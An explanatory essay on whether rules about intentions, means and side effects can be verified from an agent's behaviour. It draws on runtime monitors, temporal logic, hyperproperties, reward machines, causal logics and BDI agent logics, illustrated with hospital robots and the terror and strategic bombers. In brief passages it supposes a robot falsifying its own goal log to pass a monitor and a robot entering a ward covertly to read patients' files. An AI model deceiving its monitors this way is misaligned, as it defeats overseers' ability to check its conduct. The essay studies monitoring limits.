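# Rules about intentions, motives and means versus side effects: can they be checked on an agent's behaviour?

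## Traces, specifications and rules about what an agent intends

Some moral and legal rules forbid an act only when the agent does it with a certain intention. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, treats harm that someone causes as a means differently from harm they merely foresee. Kant's ethics forbids using a person merely as a means, and contract law requires the parties to act in good faith.

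Engineers who check whether a system keeps its rules mostly work with rules about behaviour rather than intentions. In runtime verification, they record what the system did and compare the record with a formal description of allowed behaviour. If an observer has such a record and wants to know whether an agent obeyed a rule about intentions, is the record enough, and if not, what else does the observer need?

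### Checking a rule against a log

A delivery robot in a hospital might have the rule "never enter the ward without permission". At each step, the hospital's computer records where the robot is, what it does and whether it has permission. The recorded sequence of states and actions from one run is called a trace. A trace specification is a rule, like the ward rule, that classifies each trace on its own as allowed or forbidden. A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether the robot followed the specification.

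Ordinary words leave room for dispute, so engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about how things go over time. Its building blocks are simple statements that are true or false at each step. The ward rule needs two: *enter* (the robot crosses into the ward at this step) and *permitted* (permission is in force at this step). To "and", "or", "not" and "if", the logic adds operators that range along the trace. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, give the standard list. G means that something holds now and at every later step, F that it holds now or at some later step, X that it holds at the next step, and U that one thing holds until another occurs. The ward rule becomes:

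G (enter → permitted)

At every step, if the robot enters, it has permission. But the English sentence has another possible reading, for which the logic offers W, "weak until":

¬enter W permitted

Under this formula, the robot must not enter before permission is given, but permission need never be given if the robot stays out. The two formulas can differ only after permission is withdrawn.

An automaton for the G formula needs only two states, *kept* and *broken*. It starts in *kept* and stays there through every step without an entry and every entry with permission. The first entry without permission moves it to *broken*, and no later step leads back. A short run looks like this:

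| Step | What happens | enter | permitted | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot waits in the corridor | no | no | kept |
| 2 | A nurse grants permission | no | yes | kept |
| 3 | The robot enters | yes | yes | kept |
| 4 | The robot leaves; the nurse withdraws permission | no | no | kept |
| 5 | The robot enters again | yes | no | broken |
| 6 | The robot leaves | no | no | broken |

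The robot violates the G formula at step 5. It satisfies the W formula throughout, because permission came at step 2, before the first entry. Whoever wrote the rule has to decide which formula they meant.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) defines a monitor as a function from a finite trace to a verdict, usually implemented as a finite-state machine. While the robot is still running, the monitor for the ward rule can report only "broken" or "not broken so far", since the next step may bring an entry without permission. For some rules, a monitor can't even report a violation. If the run could go on for ever, no finite trace can settle whether the robot obeys the rule "whenever a patient calls, the robot eventually comes", because the robot may still answer an earlier call and a new call may still go unanswered. Such rules are common. *Runtime Verification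 for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) cites a suite of 97 formulas, drawn from a collection of software specification patterns, and for 43 of them a monitor can never reach a conclusive verdict, whatever it reads.

Some airport rules have the same form as the ward rule. One formula that Luvini and colleagues use requires, at every step, that an aircraft on a runway have authorization to line up there. They tested the logic on 1,495 artificial situations with known answers, and it returned the expected verdict every time. On real radio traffic, their best configuration found 92% of the violations that human annotators had marked, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are rough because the test set held only 12 violations. Still, the contrast suggests that most of the errors occur before the logic is applied, when software turns speech and surveillance data into a trace. Luvini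 and colleagues also note that a verdict holds only relative to the trace. If the controller gave the authorization before the recording began, the monitor will report it as missing.

### Policies, environment models and rewards

A trace shows what an agent did on one occasion. The agent's policy is its full rule for choosing actions, including in situations that never arose in the trace. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose one robot always waits for permission, while another waits only while a nurse is in the corridor. If the nurse never leaves, the two robots can produce the same trace and the monitor passes both, even though their policies differ.

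An environment model gives the possible results of each action and their probabilities. It usually takes the form of a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the ward door sticks one time in ten, then "push the door" leads into the ward with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the corridor with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A full MDP also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses "environment" to mean an MDP without its reward function.

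Abel and colleagues ask what a designer might want from an agent. The designer can name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies from better to worse, or rank trajectories, which are runs of states and actions like the robot's trace. The ward rule, as written in the formula, applies to trajectories. "Use no robot that would ever enter without permission" applies to policies, and nobody can apply it from one run alone. They prove that each of these three types includes tasks that no ordinary reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step, can express.

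An automaton's ability to track history is also useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trying actions and collecting reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach rewards to a finite automaton. A labelling function translates each step of the run into a set of events, the events move the automaton from state to state, and the automaton's state determines which rewards the agent can earn. In their example, the agent has to bring coffee to an office. Picking up the coffee moves the machine into a second state, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in that state. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. A hospital could use the ward automaton in the same way and reward the robot for deliveries only while the automaton is in the state *kept*. The robot then has to choose its actions based on both its location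 in the building and the machine's state. A reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the robot has visited a room.

Between them, a door sensor and a register of permissions can record everything in the ward formula. If the rule were instead "never enter the ward in order to read the patients' files", the log would still record the entry, but "in order to" relates that entry to something the robot is trying to achieve. Philosophers have their own standard case for studying that relation.

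### The two bombers

The case draws on the British air war against Germany. According to Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, British orders in June 1940 still required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, Bomber Command was telling crews to aim at the centre of a city. Bennett's 1980 Tanner Lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, helped turn the contrast into a standard thought experiment, and in 1987 Michael Bratman developed it into the version that Di Nucci quotes in full.

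Two pilots each plan to help win a war by bombing the same enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrify the population and weaken the enemy's war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a great deal, and has concluded that destroying the factory will help the war effort enough to outweigh their deaths.

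Bennett insists on holding everything else equal, including the number of deaths and the probability of causing them. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, also gives the pilots the same target. A children's hospital stands beside a military facility, and the terror bomber hits the facility only because that is the best way to make an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital. Both pilots make the same movements, cause the same immediate effects and win the war. Someone with a log of the bombs' coordinates might therefore be able to identify the terror bomber in Bratman's version, but not in McMahan's.

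Both pilots have the same end, victory. A means is an effect that the agent brings about because it helps to reach the end. In Terror Bomber's plan, the bombs kill people, the deaths cause terror, and the terror weakens the enemy, which leads to victory. The deaths are a means because he brings them about to help reach victory. In Strategic Bomber's plan, the bombs destroy a factory, and its loss leads to victory. He foresees that the bombs will also kill people, but his plan does not depend on those deaths, so they are a side effect.

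Bennett diagrams the two chains and observes that they can be identical up to the deaths and differ only in what the deaths cause. It is therefore a mistake to call the terror bomber's killing more "direct", since the other pilot also drops bombs on people.

Intention covers means as well as ends. Terror Bomber intends the deaths even if he does not want them for their own sake and would welcome another way to frighten the population. Both pilots know that the raid will kill children, so foresight does not distinguish them. Bennett distinguishes them with an idea from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), that what someone intends depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. The belief that children will die helps to explain why Terror Bomber flies, but not why Strategic Bomber does.

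Everyday language blurs the distinction between a means and a foreseen side effect a little. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber may kill the children *intentionally*, since the pilot knows what will happen and goes ahead, but denies that the pilot *intends* to kill them. This narrower notion of intending separates a means from a foreseen side effect.

A motive is the reason an agent wants its end. Either pilot might want victory out of love of country, hatred of the enemy or hope of a promotion, but none of these motives changes the role of the deaths in his plan. Anscombe treats motive as broader than intention. One of her examples is revenge, which is a response to something already done.

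Lawyers use "motive" more loosely. Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, describes how it can mean either an emotion, such as jealousy or greed, or a person's ultimate objective. He discusses *Inglis*, in which a mother gave her comatose son a lethal dose of heroin to end what she saw as his suffering. On the narrower usage, his death was her means, stopping his suffering was her end, and compassion was her motive. The court convicted her of murder because she intended to kill him. As Güver reports the reasoning, it would have made no difference if she had wanted to be rid of her least favourite child.

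### Three rules and the question of access

According to the doctrine of double effect, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result even where it would be impermissible to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Under the doctrine, Terror Bomber's raid is impermissible, while Strategic Bomber's may be permissible if it also meets further conditions, such as proportion between the harm and the good.

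*The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself* quotes Kant's rule that everyone must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people use shopkeepers and bus drivers as means every day without wronging them. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld reports a widespread view that nobody can specify precisely when a person violates the ban on treating people merely as means, and she sets out to refute it.

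Montana Code Annotated's *Implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing* (1987) defines good faith in contracts as honesty in fact and following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing.

Someone who wants to apply these rules to a pilot, a trading partner or a hospital robot may have only the log of a single run. Other observers may know the agent's whole policy, may be able to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes, or may be able to inspect the agent's internals and read the plan it is following. Which of these kinds of access does each rule require?

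## Why identical traces can differ in permissibility

Of all these kinds of access, the log of a single run is usually the easiest to get. For a rule about intentions it is sometimes not enough, and a short argument explains why:

1. A trace specification gives identical traces the same verdict.
2. Two agents with different intentions can produce identical traces.
3. A rule about intentions can forbid what one of these agents does and permit what the other does.
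4. So no trace specification agrees with the rule in every case.

The first premise follows from what a trace specification is. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) defines a norm as a set N of runs. A run complies with the norm if it belongs to N and violates it otherwise. McMahan's two pilots, a terror bomber and a strategic bomber, hit the same target beside the same hospital and leave the same trace t. Both therefore comply if t belongs to N, and both violate the norm if it doesn't. Suppose the strategic bomber's raid meets the other conditions of double effect, so that the doctrine permits it. Then N misclassifies one of the pilots whether or not it contains t.

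The way N is written makes no difference. N could be a formula of temporal logic, a finite automaton, a program with unlimited memory or an infinite table with a separate verdict for every trace. Each of these is a function from traces to verdicts, so it gives only one verdict for t. An engineer can overcome a limit of finite automata by adding a counter to a reward machine. Seeing the whole infinite trace, instead of a finite part of it, would settle whether the robot answers every patient's call, but neither change would help with the two pilots.

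If nearly everyone who leaves trace t has an innocent purpose, a specification that passes t will still nearly always be right. It will be wrong about the others, and a more complex formula can't reduce that error while the traces stay the same.

Some philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, reject the third premise because they deny that an agent's intention determines whether an act is permissible. The second premise is open to a more practical doubt, since agents with different intentions often eventually act differently.

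### The tyrant and the drowning man

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill replies to a case from the Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant saves him from drowning only to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone should call this rescue morally right, and concluded that the rightness of saving a drowning man depends very much on the motive.

Mill answers that Davies has confused motive with intention. He holds that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. It affects what we should think of the agent, but it affects the morality of the act only if it makes a difference to the act. The tyrant differs from a benevolent rescuer in more than motive. Mill says "the act itself is different" because the tyrant's rescue is only the first step of something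 far worse than leaving the man to drown.

Mill's reply suggests that someone checking a log should wait to see what happens next. When the enemy is lying on the deck, the tyrant's trace may be the same as a benevolent rescuer's. If the log continues into the dungeon, the traces diverge, and the tyrant violates the ordinary trace rule "never torture anyone". The torture doesn't quite prove what he intended at sea, since he might have rescued his enemy out of kindness and turned cruel the next day. But that explanation becomes hard to believe if the log shows that he ordered the rack made ready before he threw the rope.

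Waiting to see what the agent does next doesn't always reveal his intention. Suppose the tyrant dies of a stroke an hour after the rescue, before he gives any orders. His trace then matches that of a kind man who died of a stroke after the same rescue. By Mill's standard the two acts still differ, because the tyrant intended the torture, but the traces don't record that intention.

The bombers are harder still to tell apart, because the terror bomber's plan requires nothing more of him once the bombs have fallen. His intention stays hidden even if nobody interrupts him. A longer log of McMahan's case contains the deaths, the ruined military facility and the victory for both pilots.

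A decision may also be needed before the behaviour is complete. A guard needs to know, before they reach the dungeon, whether the tyrant may take his enemy aboard.

### When a log is enough

Bulling and colleagues give a formal condition for when an observer with limited information can detect a violation. They note that earlier work often assumed perfect monitors, whereas a real one may observe only some events. Let R be the set of all runs that a system can produce. They model a monitor as a function m that assigns to each run r a set m(r), containing every run that the monitor considers possible when r takes place. The monitor detects a violation on r exactly when all the runs in m(r) violate the norm:

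m(r) ∩ N = ∅

If some runs in m(r) comply and others violate, the monitor can return neither verdict. Bulling and colleagues call this outcome indifference.

They then study monitors built from linear temporal logic formulas. Each monitor sorts runs into classes and can't distinguish runs within a class. It never raises a false alarm, because the true run is always among those consistent with what it observes, but it may miss violations. They prove that it catches every violation exactly when no class contains both a compliant and a violating run.

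In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the narrow stretch together. One monitor observes only whether the car from the left ever gets across before the other has crossed, so it misses a run in which both cars enter together and leave together. Bulling and colleagues get a complete monitor by combining three incomplete ones. A run remains possible for the combined monitor only if it is consistent with what all three observe, so the classes of runs it cannot tell apart become smaller. Deciding whether a given combination is good enough is PSPACE-complete, as is checking a temporal-logic formula against a system.

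Their runs are sequences of states that don't include intentions, but the condition is easy to extend. Let a run be a pair (t, i), where t is the trace and i is the intention behind it. A monitor that reads only the log cannot distinguish (t, i) from (t, i′), so it can detect a violation exactly when every intention that could have produced t is forbidden. The log with the rack comes close to meeting this condition. The trace shared by McMahan's pilots doesn't meet it, because one pilot's intention is permitted and the other's is forbidden.

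An observer in this position can try to observe more or settle for a different rule. Alechina, Dastani and Logan choose a different rule because better observation may be costly or impossible. They show how to construct an approximation of the ideal norm that the available monitor can check perfectly. Any such approximation has to treat the two pilots' raids alike. A strict version forbids both, including the raid that the doctrine would allow, while a lenient version permits both, including the terror bombing.

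### Recording intentions in the log

The most direct way to observe more is to write the intention into the trace. Suppose a hospital robot stores its current goals as data, and the hospital's computer copies them into the log at every step. The rule "never enter the ward in order to read the patients' files" might then become:

G (enter → ¬goal_files)

The same two-state automaton that checked for permission can check this formula, but the formula isn't quite right, because a robot might have the goal of reading the files tomorrow and enter today only to deliver medicine. The log therefore has to record which goal each action serves, with a proposition such as *enter_for_files*, so the rule becomes G ¬enter_for_files.

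The new entries make the traces different, so the argument from identical traces no longer applies to them, though it isn't refuted. But the check now depends on whether those entries are true. A robot that writes its own log can record a delivery whenever it goes to read the files, and the monitor will pass it. For a human pilot, there is no labelled variable to copy.

It is also unclear whether a single run can contain an intention. If intending something partly means being disposed to act differently in other circumstances, an observer will want to know about other runs.

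### Judging the whole policy

An agent's policy and its environment together determine the set of traces, or runs, that the agent could produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces, and a hyperproperty as a set of trace properties, which makes it a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is one of its members. Secure information flow and service level agreements are the paper's examples of requirements that need hyperproperties. If a company promises a certain average response time over all runs, for example, no single run can show whether it keeps the promise.

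*Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from information flow. A small machine has secret and public inputs and outputs, and any two runs with the same public inputs must also have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs. In one run, the machine receives no input at first and switches on its public output at the second step. In another, it receives a secret input, and the public output stays off at the second step. Either run would be harmless if the machine always behaved that way. Together they violate the requirement, because an attacker who knows the machine can tell from the public output whether the secret input arrived.

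Linear temporal logic can't express this requirement, since its formulas refer to one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) therefore adds quantifiers over traces to it, and calls the result HyperLTL. In that logic, a hospital could require that its robot's visits to the ward depend only on the deliveries it has to make:

∀t ∀t′: G (order_t ↔ order_t′) → G (enter_t ↔ enter_t′)

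Here *order* means that the ward has ordered medicine, and the subscripts show which trace each statement is about. If two runs contain the same orders at the same steps, they must also contain the same entries, wherever the patients' files are. Suppose the robot makes extra visits on days when a nurse has left the files on display. Each day's log may look innocent, but two logs with the same orders and different entries prove a violation. To prove that the robot complies, an observer has to cover every pair of runs, which normally requires the policy and a model of the environment.

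The formula is useful only if the position of the files varies. If they are always in the ward, a robot that enters to read them can have the same set of traces as a robot that enters to deliver medicine. Robots with the same set of traces satisfy the same hyperproperties, so the original argument about single traces also applies to sets of traces.

### Two robots and a screen

Two robots, Courier and Snoop, each stand in a corridor with a box of medicine. Each can go to the ward, go to the office or stay where it is. The box unloads automatically in the ward. Courier's only goal is to deliver the medicine, and Snoop's only goal is to see the patients' files. Achieving its goal has a value of 1 for each robot. In environment A, a screen showing the files hangs in the ward. In environment B, the staff have moved the screen to the office.

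| Action | Result in A | Value for Courier | Value for Snoop | Result in B | Value for Courier | Value for Snoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the ward | medicine delivered, files seen | 1 | 1 | medicine delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the office | nothing | 0 | 0 | files seen | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | nothing | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

In A, both robots go to the ward with probability 1. They have the same policy and leave the same trace, although seeing the files is a side effect for Courier and the goal for Snoop. A robot that goes to the ward with probability p has an expected value of p on either scale, so the ranking of all possible policies in A is the same for both ends. In B, Courier still goes to the ward, but Snoop goes to the office.

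The comparison works only if the robots know where the screen is and plan accordingly. A robot that goes to the ward out of habit will go there in B too, however the habit began. One could combine A and B in a single larger MDP, with the position of the screen as part of the state. The robots would then have different policies, but the policies would differ only in states that never occur while the screen hangs in the ward. Whether A and B are modelled as one MDP or two, the observer has to find out what the robot does in a situation that the log doesn't contain.

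Even B may not reveal every motive. Suppose a third robot values a delivery at 2 and a look at the files at 1. In A it goes to the ward for both reasons, and in B it goes there for the delivery, as Courier does. To expose its interest in the files, someone has to put the screen back in the ward and remove the medicine. Courier then has no reason to enter, but the third robot does. Behavioural tests of intention depend on choosing changes that make robots with different motives act differently.

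### Tasks about what an agent could do

A theorem in reinforcement learning has a similar structure. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this instruction without ever returning, as long as it always could. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what could or must be true.

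Unlike an ordinary reward function R(s,a), a modal reward function R◇(s,a,τ) also depends on τ, the environment's transition probabilities. The reward can therefore depend on which states the agent could reach, as well as which ones it does reach.

Skalse and Abate compare ordinary and modal rewards by how they rank policies. An ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to a modal one in a given environment if both rank all policies in the same order, and robustly equivalent if this holds in every environment. A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward gives the same ranking as it in every environment, so that its dependence on τ makes no real difference. They prove that every modal reward has a contingently equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but a non-vacuous one has no robustly equivalent ordinary reward.

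The positive half is true because, when τ is fixed, R◇ assigns a number to each state and action, and these numbers form an ordinary reward function. The negative half follows almost immediately from the definition of "vacuous", so the important question is whether natural tasks are non-vacuous. A small case shows that the instruction about returning is non-vacuous.

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, next to a storeroom. The modal reward is −1 for every step it spends in a place from which it can't return to the corridor, and 0 otherwise. In one building, the storeroom door opens from both sides, while in another it locks behind the robot. A policy of staying in the corridor scores 0 in both buildings. A policy of entering the storeroom and remaining there also scores 0 in the first building, because the robot could leave even though it doesn't, but it scores lower in the second.

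But each policy produces the same trace of states and actions in both buildings, which differ only in a door that the robot never tries to open from inside. An ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same total in both, so it can't rank the two policies as equal in one building and unequal in the other.

Skalse and Abate don't think that a separate reward function for each environment solves the problem. The designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can return, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. Even so, modal tasks are easier in one respect than those Abel and colleagues found, some of which no ordinary reward can express even in a single known environment. Skalse and Abate add that linear temporal logic can't express modal tasks either, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. Computation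 tree logic can express many of them, because its formulas describe the different futures that branch off from a state.

Only the negative half of this holds for intentions. Snoop's interest in the files shows in what it would do if the screen were elsewhere, and no function of the states and actions in A can capture that. The positive half fails because specifying environment A doesn't settle whether the robot is Courier or Snoop, as specifying the building settles whether the robot can return to the corridor. Courier and Snoop have the same policy in A, so no reward function can rank one above the other there without ranking a policy above itself. Skalse and Abate's modal facts are about the environment, but an intention is a fact about the agent, so a rule about intentions has to take the agent as a further input, or at least the agent's choices across several environments.

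In B, however, a plain trace rule is enough. "Never enter the office" stops Snoop without restricting Courier, provided no robot has an innocent errand there. A designer who controls the building can sometimes arrange it so that robots with innocent purposes and robots with forbidden ones go to different rooms, and then a door sensor is enough to check the rule.

### Finding causes on a trace

An agent that brings about an effect as a means expects it to help cause the end, so looking for causes in the log might reveal the means. Several recent logics use David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals to define when one part of a trace causes another. Roughly, Lewis holds that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens.

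Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, use traces as the worlds. In their example, an elevator keeps moving between the bottom and middle floors of a three-floor building. If it had ever moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor, because it reaches that floor on all the closest traces where it moves up twice in a row. It also *might* have reached the top floor two steps after the start, because it does so on at least one of those traces.

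Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, set out the conditions under which one property of a trace causes another:

- The cause and the effect both hold on the observed trace.
- The closest traces on which the cause fails also lack the effect.
- No narrower property meets both of these conditions.

How close a trace is to the observed one usually depends only on its inputs. One trace is closer than another if the inputs where it differs from the observed trace are a subset of the inputs where the other differs.

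*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the definition with a machine that has inputs x and y and an output e. On the observed trace, x and e hold at every step. The cause of "e occurs at some point" is "x occurs at some point". "Either y occurs at the start or x occurs at some point" is too broad, because a narrower property is enough. "x occurs at every step" is too narrow, because e would still occur later if only the first x were missing.

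In the bombers' case, the system is the enemy government. Its inputs are the loss of the factory and the deaths of the children, and its output is surrender. If losing the factory is necessary and sufficient for surrender, the closest trace without the deaths still ends in surrender, so the deaths are not the cause. If the deaths are necessary and sufficient instead, the closest trace without them does not end in surrender, so the deaths are the cause. The log records the same three events in both cases, so the definition needs a model of the system to determine what would have happened on the traces that nobody observed.

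The computation can also be very expensive. Finkbeiner and colleagues gave the first complete algorithm for effects that a finite automaton over infinite traces can describe. Its output is another automaton, which describes the cause. Carelli and colleagues studied how large this automaton has to be. When the effect is a safety property, meaning that a finite piece of the trace is enough to reveal any violation, they prove an upper bound of

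n · 2^(s · 2^O(e))

where n is the length of the trace's finite description, s the size of the system and e the size of the effect's description. The bound is exponential in the system and doubly exponential in the effect. They also prove the first lower bounds, which show that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. In practice the system tends to be much larger than the effect, so the single exponential in s may be the greater obstacle.

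A pilot's intention depends on the causal chain he believed in and acted on, so even the true cause of the surrender wouldn't reveal it. If the enemy surrendered because the children died, Strategic Bomber still didn't intend their deaths, because he was relying on the loss of the factory. If the enemy surrendered because it lost the factory, Terror Bomber was mistaken about what would work, but he still intended the deaths.

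The same definition is more useful when applied to the agent instead of the system. The screen's position is then an input to the robot, and the robot's entry into the ward is an output. For Snoop, the closest trace with the screen in the office contains no entry, so the screen's presence in the ward caused Snoop to enter. Courier still enters in the closest such trace. This distinguishes the two robots correctly, but applying the definition requires the observer to have a model of how the robot makes its choices. Such a model is easiest to obtain when the agent stores its goals and plans as explicit data.

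## Intentions stored in the agent: belief-desire-intention logics and programs

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data and uses them to choose its actions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe these as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The model comes from Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which also contains his example of the two bombers. In a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is less interested in the moral principle than in the everyday psychology behind it.

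### What an intention does

Bratman treats intentions as partial plans that the agent is committed to carrying out, and argues that they do not reduce to beliefs and desires. A pilot may want both to win the war and to stay at home. Once he intends to fly, he has settled the question and can start planning the flight.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists what Bratman expects of an intention, and the list distinguishes Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber. An intention gives the agent the problem of how to carry it out. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to hit the factory, but not how to kill the children.

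An intention also rules out options that conflict with it. Suppose a night raid would be safer for the crew, but the school is empty at night. Terror Bomber can't choose the night raid without giving up his plan to kill the children, but Strategic Bomber can, and would probably be glad to spare them.

Finally, agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed. If the children are away on a trip and survive the raid, Terror Bomber has failed and has a reason to come back. Strategic Bomber has no such reason, provided he destroyed the factory.

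These differences appear in the pilots' planning, or in circumstances that may never arise, so a log of one raid may not record them. A logic of intention is meant to express them as conditions on what an agent believes and chooses.

### Intention as a persistent goal

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of belief and choice. According to Creel's thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), Cohen and Levesque meant the theory as a specification for designers of artificial agents, not as a logic for the agents to reason with.

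As Creel and colleagues restate it, the theory starts from possible worlds, each of which is one complete timeline of events. BEL(φ) means that φ is true in every timeline that the agent considers possible. CHOOSE(φ) means that φ is true in every timeline that the agent has chosen. An agent may choose only timelines that it considers possible, a condition known as realism. The definition of intention then takes three steps:

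1. An achievement goal is something that the agent believes is false now and chooses to have true later.

   A-GOAL(φ) = BEL(¬φ) ∧ CHOOSE(LATER φ)

2. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent doesn't drop before it believes either that φ has come true or that φ never will.

   P-GOAL(φ) = A-GOAL(φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(G ¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

3. An intention to do an action is a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it.

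Similarly, an agent intends to bring about a state of affairs when it has a persistent goal to bring it about by some action and to believe, just before acting, that it is about to do so.

A case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the belief beforehand matters. A man is driving off to kill his uncle. The plan upsets him so badly that he swerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man intended to kill his uncle and did kill him, but he didn't carry out his intention, because he didn't believe that he was about to kill anyone. So even with a log of an agent's intentions and actions, an observer who only checks whether the two match can wrongly conclude that the agent carried out an intention.

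The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that the definition oddly prevents an agent from intending the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is not yet true, and the agent knows it has just done the action. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intended action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack can intend a second swing of the axe because he expects a deeper cut from it. Their amended definition therefore includes an action's purpose, which the hospital's log also had to include before a monitor could check the rule about reading patients' files.

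### The dentist

The logic must not imply that someone who intends p and believes that p brings about q also intends q. Otherwise, Strategic Bomber would intend the children's deaths. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call this the side-effect or package deal problem, and illustrate it with a visit to the dentist.

Suppose a patient has a cavity that doesn't hurt yet. She intends to have it filled and believes that the filling will hurt. Realism requires that she consider every timeline she has chosen possible. Her chosen timelines all include the filling, and she believes it will hurt, so they all include pain. Since she also believes that she isn't in pain now, pain is one of her achievement goals. Under realism, she has also chosen anything else she is certain of, such as the sun rising tomorrow.

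Whether pain is also a persistent goal depends on what she comes to believe later. Suppose she hears about a new anaesthetic the day before her appointment and decides that the filling might be painless. She can now stop choosing pain while still choosing the filling. Because she stops before believing that she has felt the pain or never will, pain was not a persistent goal and she didn't intend it.

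But suppose she stays certain that the filling will hurt, and then has it done. She chooses the pain for as long as she chooses the filling, and stops choosing both when she believes that both have happened. The pain then meets every condition for a persistent goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that Cohen and Levesque's agents avoid intending a side effect only if they stop expecting it at some point. Creel and colleagues keep persistent goals in their amended theory, and admit that it handles side effects "for the wrong reasons".

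This is a serious problem for applying double effect. If Strategic Bomber never doubts that the raid will kill the children, their deaths are a persistent goal for him, as they are for Terror Bomber. The logic then does not distinguish the two pilots, even though philosophers use them to explain the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm.

### Intention as a separate attitude

Rao and Georgeff's logic has three basic operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND, so intention isn't defined in terms of anything else. GOAL covers the desires that an agent has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent with one another.

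Their possible worlds are trees instead of timelines. Each tree has one past and many possible futures, and its branches represent the agent's options. If the agent is unsure about the facts, it considers several trees possible. A statement is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch from the present, and *optional* if it holds on at least one. The agent believes whatever is true in every tree it considers possible. Goals and intentions are defined the same way, with one set of trees for goals and another for intentions.

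Rao and Georgeff replace realism with a condition they call strong realism. Every tree the agent considers possible must have a copy, with some branches cut away, among the agent's goal trees. Every goal tree must have a similarly cut-down copy among the intention trees. But there may also be goal and intention trees that are not copies of anything the agent considers possible.

Those extra trees solve the patient's problem. The following three statements can all be true of her at once:

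BEL(inevitable G (filling → pain))

INTEND(inevitable F filling)

¬INTEND(inevitable F pain)

Suppose she has two intention trees. One is a pruned copy of a tree she considers possible, and in it the filling hurts. The other is an extra tree in which the filling is painless. She intends the filling because it takes place in both trees, but she doesn't intend the pain, which occurs in only one, however firmly she believes it will come. She can still use that belief when she plans her day, for instance by bringing a strong painkiller.

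This gives the right answer about the patient, but the logic allows that answer without requiring it. Another patient, who wants the pain, could have the same beliefs and the same intention to get the filling, with pain in all of her intention trees. Whoever builds the model distinguishes the two patients by including or leaving out the painless tree. It is also psychologically odd that a patient should need an intention tree she considers impossible in order not to intend her own pain.

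Rao and Georgeff also describe how long an intention lasts. They define three commitment strategies:

| Strategy | The agent keeps intending φ until | When the patient gives up the filling |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | only when she believes she has had it |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬BEL(optional F φ) | also if the dentist has to pull the tooth out |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or ¬GOAL(optional F φ) | also if she decides to live with the cavity |

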